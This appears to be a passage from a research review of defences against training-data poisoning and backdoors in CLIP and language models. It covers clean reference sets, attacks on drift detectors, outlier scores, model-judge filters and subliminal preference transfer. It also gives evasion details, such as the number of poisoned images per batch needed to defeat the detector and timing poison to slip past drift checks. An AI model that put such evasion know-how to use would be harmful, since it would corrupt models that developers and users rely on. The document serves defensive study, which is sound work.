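Even a little poison in a reference set can make a defense that relies on it fail. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave a detector 100 clean reference images, and it caught 99.95% of the poisoned images in the training data. When one of the 100 was poisoned, it caught 3%. For a method that removes backdoors from trained models, 8 poisoned images among 1,000 reference images raised the attack success rate after repair from 13% to 82%. People can't reliably pick out clean examples by inspection, because they did little better than chance when a poisoned image had the right label.

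Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, uses distribution shift to find a clean set. If a model trains on clean images and then predicts the labels of poisoned ones, its loss should be high. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split of the dataset that gives the highest loss on one part after training on the other. Trying every split would take too long, so it gives each image a weight and adjusts the weights gradually. The selected images were all clean under a wide range of attacks, and there were enough of them for other defences to use.

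A defender can easily get a clean reference set from web text. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has only a one-in-4,000 chance of including any poison, and even a sample of a million has a 78% chance of being entirely clean. But a small sample leaves out most topics. On an obscure subject, much of the available material could be poisoned, and a random sample would not help there. Meta-Sift might not help either, because training on cooking pages and testing on cricket pages also gives a high loss, so its search could end up separating topics instead of separating poisoned pages from clean ones.

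Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use far fewer trusted examples but require some that are known to be poisoned. For CIFAR-10, they used two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset turns each image i into a representation, and the method estimates the probability that the image is poisoned as

ĝ_i = Σ_j exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ s_ij).

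The sums run over the 22 verified images. Here s_ij is the similarity between the representations of images i and j, and g_j is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ, learned beforehand, determines how much the most similar images count. SAGE removes any image whose estimate is at least 0.5.

In every test of three clean-label attacks without triggers, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in the training set. It reduced the attacks' success rates from 15–100% to 5% or less. It was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, reducing their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

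In the same tests on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift found at most 21% of the poison. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Meta-Sift is designed to select a small set of clean images, and Han and colleagues had to reverse its ranking to use it as a filter.

SAGE also removed between 0.5% and 1% of the clean images. At that rate, it would delete at least 5 million clean documents from a corpus of a billion. Its accuracy depended on having clean examples from every class. When Han and colleagues chose the clean examples without regard to class, it removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images. If a corpus had 100,000 slices, verifying two documents from each would require 200,000 checks, which would take one person about 18 years at ten minutes per check.

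Finding the two poisoned examples would be even harder. Someone checking documents at random would need to go through about 8 million to find two of the 250. More plausibly, a user would report strange behaviour and an investigator would trace it to a few documents. SAGE could then help find the rest, provided they resemble the ones found. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could prevent this by making the poisoned examples more varied, but they haven't tested such an attack. Against skewed selection, SAGE would have no verifiably poisoned examples to start from.

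### Attacks on drift detectors

A drift detector can itself let poison in. Antivirus companies use such detectors to pick out unfamiliar files, which analysts check and add to the training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, simulated an attacker who exploits this process by submitting harmless programs that contain a trigger. Because the programs look unusual, the detector selects them for training, where they are correctly labelled "harmless". The attacker later puts the same trigger into malware. The attack succeeds if the malware is classified as harmless and is not among the 500 files that the detector ranks as most unusual.

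On a set of Windows programs, 100 poisoned files were enough for triggered malware to pass the malware classifier as harmless in 87–100% of cases. Evading both the classifier and the detector was harder, and adding more poison sometimes reduced the attacker's success. One detector compresses each file into a few numbers and measures its distance from the average harmless file. It must also reconstruct the original files from those numbers, so the numbers must differ between poisoned files. In one experiment, as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000, the mean distance of triggered malware from the average harmless file doubled, from 1.15 to 2.33. The distance didn't grow like this with a larger detector, which had more room to represent the files.

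Larger changes to the malware could also backfire, because they produced patterns that were new to the detector. This happened less with a detector that measures distance from the boundary between harmless and malicious files, because a large change can push malware so far onto the harmless side that it looks like a typical harmless file. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use therefore can't be sure that a stronger trigger will help.

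Attackers can also evade detection by timing their poison. Hinder and colleagues prove that a detector comparing two adjacent periods of equal length misses exactly those changes that repeat with that length. For example, if poison always arrives in the first week of the month, any two one-month periods contain the same amount. In simulations with such a repeating change, the detector's p-values were mostly between 0.27 and 0.39, too high to indicate a shift. Using several detectors with different period lengths catches many of these changes.

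An attacker might set off alarms on purpose. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that false drift can make a system adapt when it shouldn't and use up the limited labels that people can provide. On the web, someone could flood a hundred unrelated subjects with harmless new pages to keep reviewers busy.

Some researchers try to limit the damage from poison that goes undetected. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who watches a model learn and chooses each new poisoned example in response. They calculate an upper bound on the harm such an attacker can do, and use it to choose training settings that trade some accuracy for safety. So far they have bounds only for estimating an average and for simple two-class classifiers.

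## How far does local outlier search get on web images and captions?

Most of the detectors described so far need enough poison to form a visible group. The best documented success on web-crawled data comes from a method that works better when poison is rare. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, applied it to CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP needs such a defence because poisoning only 0.01% of its training data, or 300 images in a set of 3 million pairs, can make an attack succeed almost every time.

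CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. For each batch of image–caption pairs, training moves each image's representation towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. There are no class labels to help a defender. In a dirty-label backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to pictures of many different things and gives them captions about, say, bananas. The image encoder learns to represent any picture with the trigger similarly to banana captions.

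### Why rare poison is isolated

The trigger affects the image encoder so strongly that poisoned images cluster in a region with few clean ones. A search of the whole dataset would therefore find many near neighbours for each poisoned image, nearly all of them also poisoned. Huang and colleagues search a random batch instead. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,000 images contains 0.2 poisoned ones on average, so a poisoned image in the batch will probably have only clean neighbours, which will be far away.

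Let d_k(x) be the k-distance of an image x, which is the distance from its representation to the kth nearest one in the batch. A large k-distance is already suspicious, but some innocent subjects are also thinly spread. The simplified local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing x with its neighbours:

SLOF(x) = (1/k) Σ d_k(x)/d_k(o),

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o. A score near 1 means that x is about as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs.

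Suppose each representation is a single number and k is 2. A batch contains one tight group of clean images at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a looser clean group at 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, and one poisoned image at 10.

| Image | Nearest two | k-distance | k-distances of those two | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, at 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Clean, at 4 | 3 and 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Clean, at 110 | 105 and 115 | 5 | 5 and 5 | 1 |
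| Poisoned, at 10 | 4 and 3 | 7 | 2 and 1 | 5.25 |

The image at 110 looks nearly as suspicious as the poisoned one by k-distance alone, but its SLOF score is ordinary. If the batch also held poisoned images at 10.5 and 11, those two would be the nearest neighbours of the one at 10, and its score would fall to 1.5. The one at 10.5 would score 0.5, lower than any clean image. The method therefore depends on poison being rare within the batch.

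Huang and colleagues also tested a variant called DAO, for "dimensionality-aware outlier". It raises each ratio in the sum to a power that depends on how many directions the data vary in around that neighbour.

### Results on three million web images

The main tests used CC3M, a collection of about 3 million captioned web images, with poison rates as low as 0.01%. Scoring the whole collection took 15 minutes on four GPUs, while older methods took 4.1 and 11.2 hours. That time doesn't include training the CLIP model that supplies the representations.

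Local outlier scores easily detected most backdoor attacks on CLIP, while existing detectors, including Anti-Backdoor Learning, Cognitive Distillation and SafeCLIP, did poorly. Cognitive Distillation, an earlier detector by some of the same researchers, looks for the smallest part of an image that still produces the same output from the network, on the theory that a trigger is small. SafeCLIP is a training method that separates safe pairs from risky ones by how well the image and caption match.

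The clean-label attack was a harder test because a poisoned picture of a banana already belongs near its true caption, so the trigger has to change less. With a ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the local outlier scores still reached an AUC of about 97%, while Cognitive Distillation was near chance. With a vision transformer (ViT), the AUC of the local outlier scores fell to about 71%.

The gap between the two models is larger in practice than the difference in AUC suggests. To catch 95% of the clean-label poison, a defender would have to flag 11% of the clean images with the ResNet-50 and 79% with the ViT, or about 330,000 and 2.4 million images in a collection of 3 million.

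But the attack on the ViT succeeded only 19% of the time. If the encoder had hardly learned the trigger, the trigger would hardly have moved the poisoned images, leaving little to detect. The low AUC may therefore be due more to the weak attack than to the transformer architecture. This is only partly reassuring, since an attacker may be satisfied with a success rate of one in five. On two other web collections, CC12M and RedCaps, the AUC for clean-label poison was about 89–90%, so the 97% is at the upper end of what the method achieved.

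### Deleting a tenth and retraining

Huang and colleagues then deleted the 10% of images with the highest scores and trained new models on the rest. The planted triggers mostly stopped working. The loss of ordinary accuracy varied between test datasets. The largest drops were in linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the finished model's representations, after an attack that used several triggers.

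Deleting a tenth of CC3M removes about 300,000 images. At a poison rate of 0.01%, at most 300 of those are poisoned, so at least 99.9% of the deletions are false alarms.

Some of those false alarms can be discarded without harm, because training on them would teach a model nothing useful. In *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, Huang describes running the detector on CC3M without adding any poison. Many of the flagged images were placeholders. Websites had replaced the original pictures with a standard "not available" image at the same address, but the dataset kept the old captions.

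### A backdoor that nobody planted

The same scan found 798 birthday-cake images in the original CC3M that behave like a backdoor. They make up 0.027% of the collection, nearly three times the share of the rarest poison in the experiments. A public model from the open-source project OpenCLIP had also learned the association.

As far as anyone knows, this was an accident. Someone may have published many versions of one stock illustration with nearly the same caption. As with the cats in hats, the detector can't tell such an accident from an attack, but a developer would probably want to remove the association either way.

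The discovery of the birthday cakes, which nobody designed as a test, is the only result here that doesn't depend on simulated poison. Researchers who plant their own triggers know roughly what a good detector should find, and might choose settings that suit it.

### What a tenth can contain

The local outlier factor corrects for subjects whose examples are thinly spread, but only if the batch contains several of them. An orchid species with 1,000 pictures in a collection of 3 million would appear an average of 0.7 times in a batch of 2,000. Its pictures would usually have other flowers as neighbours, so they might look as isolated as poison. A tenth of CC3M could hold every picture of 300 such subjects.

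Average accuracy on standard tests could hide a loss of this kind, because those tests cover only a limited set of subjects. Measuring it would require comparing deletion rates for common and rare subjects. The closest evidence comes from another filter that uses neighbours, which Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, ran on data without any poison. They mixed equal numbers of examples from four sources, and the filter deleted 20% of the mixture, very unevenly:

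| Source of the clean examples | Share deleted |
|---|---|
| CC3M | 41% |
| CIRR | 26% |
| COCO, training images | 7% |
| COCO, validation images | 6% |

People wrote the COCO captions for the dataset in a fairly uniform style, while the CC3M captions come from the web and vary much more. When run on CC3M alone, the filter deleted only 5% of it. Adding the more uniform COCO data made the web images look more like outliers, so a developer who mixes sources could remove much of one source without noticing.

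### Two later tests that disagree

Two papers from 2026 used Huang and colleagues' detector as a baseline for their own methods. Li and colleagues tested it on 19 attacks, mostly with smaller datasets, and it caught an average of 7.4% of the poison. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, tested nine attacks on CC3M at a poison rate of 0.5%, and report that it could catch all the poison while flagging an average of 7.9% of the clean images. The results for two kinds of attack show how far apart the papers are:

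| Attack | Li and colleagues: poison caught | Li and colleagues: clean flagged | Chen and colleagues: poison caught | Chen and colleagues: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch as trigger | 4.8% | 5.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| BadCLIP | 13.2% | 5.0% | 100% | 8.7% |

BadCLIP optimizes its trigger against CLIP's representations. In Li and colleagues' test of the patch, deleting images at random would have worked as well as local outlier search. They trained on only 100,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M, so their model may have learned poorer representations.

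The choice of encoder could also matter. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues measured how densely images were packed around each example, using a ready-made CLIP model that had never seen the poison. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, this caught 3–7% of the poison in four of five successful attacks, about what chance would give. If the baseline also relied on an encoder that hadn't learned the trigger, that would explain its failure.

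Chen and colleagues' table can't count as an independent replication of the original results, although its figures appear to confirm them. If a detector catches all the poison while flagging 2.1% of clean images, every poisoned image scores above the other 97.9%, so the AUC must be at least 97.9%. The paper gives 95.3%. For another attack, the AUC must be at least 96.7%, but the paper gives 84.5%. Four of its AUCs for this detector are also identical to those Huang and colleagues published for the ViT, although Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-50. Neither paper establishes how well the method works when other researchers use it.

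### Using the captions as well

Both 2026 papers propose detectors that use captions as well as images. Chen and colleagues' method predicts a caption's representation from its image and measures how far the real caption's representation is from the prediction. It treats the 100 worst mismatches as probable poison, then searches for other captions that resemble theirs. To catch all the poison, it had to flag 5.8% of clean images on average and 11.5% for the clean-label attack.

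The first step alone wasn't enough against clean-label poison, as one would expect when the captions are true, and the attack still succeeded 37% of the time. The second step reduced this to 0.8%, because the attacker had written the captions from a few templates, which made them similar. When Chen and colleagues replaced the templates with varied descriptions and also optimized the trigger, the detector still worked, but the share of clean images it flagged rose from 5.8% to 11.4%.

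TraceGuard, Li and colleagues' filter, treats an image-caption pair as suspicious if the nearest images have captions quite unlike its own, or if the nearest captions belong to quite different images. It also counts phrases that recur across suspicious pairs. It uses ready-made encoders, so it needs no training run on the suspect data. Across the 19 attacks, it removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples on average.

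Removing most of the poison didn't always stop the attack. In one case, TraceGuard deleted 91% of the poison, but after retraining the attack succeeded at least as often as before. When the researchers deleted only the poison TraceGuard had detected and kept all the clean data, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Deleting the remaining poison brought the rate down to 1.6%.

TraceGuard's results were also sensitive to details that a defender can't control. In the main test, where the deletion figures imply a poison rate of about 0.3%, it found every poisoned example from the BadCLIP++ attack. In a separate test with newly sampled data, it found none at any of the four poison rates tested below 5%. Changing the ready-made encoder from a ResNet-50 to a ViT reduced detection of BadCLIP++ from 100% to 1% but raised detection of a different attack from 0% to 99.6%. Since defenders don't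 know which attack to expect, they have no obvious way to choose between the encoders.

### A thousand times more data

CC3M is small by current standards, but the detector compares each image only with others in a batch of fixed size, so its running time grows in proportion to the dataset. The scan that took 15 minutes on four GPUs would take about ten days for 3 billion images, which a large developer could easily afford.

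Rare poisoned images would also stay isolated. If a dataset of 3 billion images contained 300 poisoned ones, two of them would almost never share a batch. But deleting a tenth of the dataset would then discard 300 million images to remove at most 300 poisoned ones.

As with the older detectors, the harder problem is getting an encoder that has learned the trigger without doing a full extra training run. Training one on a random sample of 3 million images would take little compute, but that sample would contain 0.3 poisoned images on average, so the encoder would probably never see the trigger. But no one has shown that 300 images are enough to plant a backdoor in CLIP at this scale, since the experiments with a constant number of poisoned documents were on language models.

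### Attackers who know the method

An attacker can defeat the detector by planting enough poisoned images that they have each other as neighbours. If the detector compares each image with 16 neighbours in a batch of 2,000, the attacker needs about 17 poisoned images per batch, or 0.85% of the dataset. That is around 25,000 images in CC3M and 25 million in a collection of 3 billion. A larger dataset therefore helps the defender, because the attacker must plant more images, and the defender can raise that number further by using smaller batches.

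Fine-tuning sets don't have this protection, because a few dozen examples can be a large share of the data. The defender would need much smaller batches, which would leave clean images with fewer good neighbours.

An attacker can also try to make poisoned images resemble their clean neighbours. Li and colleagues tested a version of this against TraceGuard by adjusting each poisoned image until its image neighbours agreed better with its caption neighbours. Even with no defence in place, this cut BadCLIP++'s success rate from 87% to 9%. If an encoder represents poisoned images much like clean ones, training on them may not teach it the behaviour the attacker wants.

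Evading the filter doesn't always weaken an attack that much. With a third attack, Li and colleagues used two wordings for the attacker's text instead of one. TraceGuard's detection rate fell from 100% to 13%, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Without any defence, the reworded attack worked about as well as the original. These tests targeted TraceGuard, so they show only that some attacks can evade a neighbour-based filter without becoming less effective. A clean-label attacker might do so more easily, since the poisoned images start out closer to clean ones.

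### Does it work on text?

No published study appears to have run this detector on a language model's training data. *Text-ADBench* (2025) tests the local outlier factor and nearest-neighbour distances, among other methods, on language-model representations of text. It covers ordinary anomalies, such as documents on an unexpected subject, but not planted poison.

Local outlier search did poorly on captions in Li and colleagues' experiments, which measured how densely texts were packed around each poisoned caption or answer. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean examples, the search caught between 0% and 5% of the poison in each of the five attacks. In two of them, the poisoned texts were packed more tightly than clean ones, the opposite of what an outlier search looks for. A random batch might separate those texts from one another, but the ready-made encoder may also have failed to distinguish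 them from clean ones.

CLIP's training suits this kind of detector. It gives each image a single representation and pulls it towards the caption's, so a trigger that changes the match between image and caption moves the image's whole representation. Training a language model doesn't require a single representation for each page. A trigger a few tokens long affects the predictions that follow it, but the average representation over a 1,700-token page might barely change. A defender could score short passages separately, but that would multiply both the items to check and the false alarms.

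Many clean pages would also be isolated in web text. In a random batch of 2,000 pages, a page in Icelandic about knitting might have no close neighbour. Searching within one language or topic would give it better neighbours. But belief manipulation concentrates on a topic, so the same search would also group the planted pages together, and they would make each other look normal.

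## Can filters catch poisoned text that looks harmless?

For text, having another language model read every example before training is simpler than searching for outliers. *Phantom Transfer*, a February 2026 study since revised, tested such model judges along with word counts, paraphrasing and several standard detectors. The judges and word counts did very well on openly suspicious poison.

### Poison that filters do catch

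The word count compares the suspect dataset with a reference set and gives each word w a ratio:

ratio(w) = f_s(w) / (f_r(w) + 1/N)

Here f_s(w) and f_r(w) are the word's share of all words in the suspect set and the reference set, and N is the size of the reference set. The filter deletes every example containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold. Suppose each set has a million words. A made-up trigger word that occurs 500 times in the suspect set and never in the reference set has a ratio of 500. An ordinary word that occurs 1,100 times in the suspect set and 1,000 times in the reference set has a ratio of about 1.1.

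The model judge, GPT-5.1-mini, first read up to 1,000 examples and described anything that looked like poisoning. It then checked every example against that description. The researchers also tested informed versions of both filters, in which the judge received a full description of the attack and the word count used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference.

| Dataset | Filters | Word count: poison caught | Word count: clean flagged | Judge: poison caught | Judge: clean flagged |
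|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an odd trigger word | Uninformed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | Informed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Text about Israeli dishes | Informed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Each filter removed the entire conventional backdoor on its own. The judge's false alarms were examples that had objectionable content but no trigger. At the same false-alarm rate, the judge would flag 60 million clean documents in a corpus of a billion. The word-count filter would probably raise false alarms on a crawl too, because every new crawl contains names and terms that the last one lacked.

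The researchers also rebuilt two earlier attacks in which an innocent-looking reply encodes the answer to a multiple-choice question. Given the codebook, a stronger judge, GPT-5, removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. But the ordinary examples used a different way of asking for answers, so the judge could have separated the two groups by the questions alone. The test doesn't show that it could distinguish a coded reply from an innocent reply to the same question.

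### A preference that the text never mentions

In the main experiments, the poison consisted of short, sensible answers to everyday questions that carried an unstated preference for one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers asked each trained model 50 variations of a question such as "Name your favorite country" and counted how often it named the target. The attack success rate averaged 51% across four models and the four targets, compared with less than 1% for models trained on clean answers.

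The table shows the share of poisoned examples that each filter flagged.

| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count, uninformed | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Word count, informed | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Judge, uninformed | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

On clean data, the uninformed word count flagged 3.6% of examples and the uninformed judge flagged 7.8%, so the judge flagged a smaller share of the poison than of the clean data. The researchers had set the word count's threshold to flag at most 5% of a clean dataset, so a rate of 4–5% is about what it would flag with no poison present.

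Most of the flagged examples had little to do with the attack. The word count flagged answers containing computer code because of their formatting. The uninformed judge flagged random passwords and a headline about an actor's death. The informed judge flagged more relevant examples. In the pro-UK set, it flagged the answer "Tea. Rain." to a request for two examples of a liquid, and an equation written as y = mx + c, the form taught in British schools. In the pro-Stalin set, it flagged the password "Vostok77". So some of the text contained faint traces of the preference, but the judge found them in only a few examples.

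### Filtering, rewriting and retraining

The researchers then trained models on what each filter left. These are the average attack success rates, each over the same 16 combinations of model and target:

| Treatment of the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random deletion of 10% | 56% |
| Word count, uninformed | 52% |
| Word count, informed | 53% |
| Judge, uninformed | 53% |
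| Judge, informed | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 36% |

Deleting examples at random can't have made the attack stronger, so differences of about five percentage points are probably noise. Paraphrasing had a larger effect on average, but the attack's success rate rose in three of the 16 combinations, once from 2% to 27%. In one answer, paraphrasing removed a British expression by changing "Bin liners" to "Trash bags". In another, it changed "Oh, love, how dreadful" to "Oh, dear, that's awful", which still sounds British. Graf and colleagues likewise found that most plain claims survive rewriting, and here the tone could survive too.

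The researchers tested five more detectors with one model, GPT-4.1 Mini. Four compare representations of the examples: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest, which flags examples that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The fifth was a classifier trained on actual poisoned examples from all four attacks, which no real defender would have.

| Target | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Classifier trained on the poison |
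|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Reagan | 76% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 65% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

The classifier had to sort examples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The paper's main text gives the classifier's accuracy as roughly 30%, while the appendix gives it as 40%. It recognized the pro-Stalin examples best, and that was the only attack it stopped. Having less training data doesn't alone explain why that attack failed, because the pro-Stalin model still had 9,346 examples, while the pro-UK attack succeeded 36% of the time with only 4,266.

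### How far the failure extends

The training sets in these experiments were entirely poisoned unless the researchers say otherwise. The representation-based detectors (activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE) look for a poisoned minority that differs from a clean majority, and a fully poisoned set has no clean majority. The researchers also computed the representations with a ready-made sentence encoder that had never trained on the poison, whereas these detectors normally use a network that has learned it. For both reasons, the detectors' failure here is weak evidence of how they would perform on a mixed dataset.

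It is even weaker evidence about rare poison in a web crawl, because this attack depends on the percentage of poisoned examples. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, and both mixtures were 40% poisoned. A commenter on the follow-up post *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggests that clean examples counteract the poison. If the attack still depends on percentage at larger scale, 250 such documents would have no effect in a corpus of a billion.

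Fine-tuning data are more exposed, because a single contributor could supply a whole dataset. The researchers also made a version in which references to Reagan triggered the preference for Catholicism. Half of that dataset was clean, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped the attack. Checks on the trained model worked better against the simple attacks than against this one.

The researchers thought the examples looked harmless, but they didn't formally test whether other people could spot the poison. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up studies in which people and model judges could often identify the preference by reading the data. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the informed judge's low detection rate, because it is easier to read a hundred answers and find what they have in common than to decide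 whether one answer, such as "Tea. Rain.", is poison.

### A behaviour that is absent from the corpus

A filter might also search for the text an attacker wants a model to produce. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) show in *Winter Soldier* that this text needn't appear in the training data. They paired secret prompts with secret responses, all made of random tokens, and trained models to give the response after the prompt, using data that contained neither in full. They used a text version of gradient matching, which makes training on the poison have some of the effect of training on the secret pair.

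Poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the amount of poison seemed to matter more than its share of the data. The researchers twice doubled the training data while halving the poison rate, and the model's accuracy on the secret response stayed at 25% the first time and fell to 20% the second. By the stated rates, each run contained about 150,000 poisoned tokens, though the paper puts the necessary amount at around 120,000. The evidence is thin because the test used only one secret response, which was five tokens long.

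This poison was easy to filter because it read like scrambled words. A public quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every poisoned text as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say that a perplexity filter would work too, but they report only the poison's average perplexity, 8.6, and not that of ordinary text. They also don't say how much clean text the quality classifier would remove. The sample they print contains fragments of the secret response, so the behaviour isn't entirely absent from the corpus. They didn't try to disguise the poison and leave that to future work.

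The poison in *Winter Soldier* therefore works at a rate low enough for a web corpus but looks suspicious, while the poison in *Phantom Transfer* looks harmless but must make up a large share of the data. Neither study shows an attack with both advantages.

Bouaziz and colleagues developed their method for a benign purpose, to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone trained on it. The owner adds the poison before publishing, then gives the suspect model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most probable next tokens. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, and the owner picked the response at random. For a model that never saw the poison, the chance of a match is therefore

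20 / 49,136 ≈ 1 in 2,457

for each token, and about 1 in 90 quadrillion for all five tokens of a response. With four secret responses and a model of 1.4 billion parameters, the researchers obtained a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵. The owner can calculate the false alarm rate exactly because the secret is random, which a defender facing an unknown attack can't do.

The mark also survived some further training. After fine-tuning on another billion clean tokens, the largest model still ranked every secret token among its top 20 predictions. The smallest model, with 135 million parameters, ranked only 20% of them that high, both before and after fine-tuning. When the model used a different tokenizer from the one the owner had assumed, 59% of the tokens still matched, but the exact calculation no longer applied. A developer who finds such text in a corpus can't conclude that its author meant harm, since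 it might be an owner's mark.

### Why a preference can pass through unrelated text

The poison in *Phantom Transfer* is related to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's preferences even though the output is about something else. In the standard demonstration, the output is only numbers and the preference is for an animal. In one such experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a model named "cat" as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers after training on numbers from a model biased towards cats. The rate was 3.1% for the untrained model and 2.9% for a model trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

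Researchers disagree about how this happens, and the answer affects what a filter could find. In experiments Anthropic describes, the effect mostly disappeared when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it had different base models. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. On this account, the signal consists of patterns specific to one model, and a human reader or an unrelated judge model would find nothing meaningful in them. A developer could still reduce the risk by finding out which model wrote the data.

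That can't be the whole explanation for *Phantom Transfer*, where text from Gemma-3 also changed models from other companies. The pro-Reagan version succeeded 96% of the time in Qwen3 and 74% in Llama 3.1, but only 6% in Gemma-4, a newer model in the same family as Gemma-3. The researchers suggest that different models learn the same associations between styles of wording and subjects. The effect was also stronger for open-ended questions, which leave more freedom in how to answer. Feng and colleagues also attribute this kind of transfer to subtle traces of meaning. If they are right, a sufficiently careful reader could find those traces.

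Other accounts concern what happens inside the models. Feng and colleagues summarize one in which making a word such as "owl" more probable does the same for certain unrelated tokens, so those tokens carry the preference. Another attributes the effect to the few places in a text where writers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a single direction in its internal representations that has roughly the same effect as the preference had on the writer.

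The *Phantom Transfer* researchers tried to reproduce their results by steering the writer model along such a direction. The resulting text expressed the preference openly but changed the trained models less. Success rates were mostly below 20% and never above 26%, even counting answers that named similar targets. The researchers found this confusing and don't rule out that other versions would work. For a defender, then, how openly a text expresses a preference is a poor guide to how much it will change a model.

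The training method also matters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that LoRA causes the effect, because the preference transferred most strongly with add-ons of intermediate size and not at all when all the parameters were trained. Feng and colleagues found that the peak at intermediate sizes disappears when the learning rate is tuned for each size. With tuned rates and the same 25,800 number sequences, a model named "cat" 87% of the time with the smallest add-on and 3% with full training. With 500,000 sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly.

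Feng and colleagues suggest that limits on training favour simple solutions, and that adopting the writer's preference is a simpler way for a model to fit the data than memorizing each example. Whatever the mechanism, the same dataset can be nearly harmless under one set of training choices and harmful under another. A developer could see little harm in a trial model, then unknowingly train the preference into the final model by using different settings.

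### One example or the whole dataset

The filters in *Phantom Transfer* used some information about the whole dataset, such as its word frequencies, but they still had to select which examples to delete. Weak evidence doesn't help much with that decision, though it can add up over many examples. As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier labels 40% of poisoned pro-UK examples and 20% of clean ones "pro-UK". If half of the dataset is poisoned, deleting everything with that label only reduces the poisoned share from 50% to 43%.

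Now suppose the defender asks only whether the dataset contains too many examples with that label. In n clean examples, the share would vary around 20% with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8/n). If a share e of the dataset is poisoned, the expected excess is

z = 0.2e / √(0.16/n) = 0.5e√n.

| Examples | Poisoned | z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 5 |
| 50,000 | 10% | 11 |
| 50,000 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 1 billion | 250 documents | 0.004 |

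A hundred examples are enough to identify a wholly poisoned dataset, even with a classifier that is useless for filtering individual examples. But testing a dataset as a whole doesn't help with rare poison in a crawl, for the same reason that the average suspicion score doesn't. It also requires knowing the normal rate, because a dataset written by British people would be flagged just as a poisoned one would.

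In practice, the defender also doesn't know which preference to test for. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to recover it from the data. Their method, SALVE, searches for the instruction s that makes the answers y to the questions x most probable, by minimizing

average of −log p(y | x, s)

over the dataset. They prove that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, no instruction does better than the one under which the model actually wrote the answers. SALVE first adjusts a list of numbers that stands in for the instruction, then has the model put it into words. It builds the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that fit the data best.

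SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences written under an instruction to prefer one of four animals. An earlier method that also has the model put the instruction into words named it in 17, and seven other search methods never did. The average loss was 0.516 with the model's default instruction, 0.437 with SALVE's instruction and 0.410 with the true instruction. SALVE also recovered traits such as sycophancy from selected subsets of a real preference dataset, even when it used a different model from the one that guided the selection.

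SALVE sometimes found a preference in data even when training on that data hadn't changed the model. These findings may not be false alarms, because the same data might have an effect under other training settings. SALVE's main weakness is likely to be mixed data. If a tenth of a dataset came from a biased writer, the best single instruction might describe the other nine tenths.

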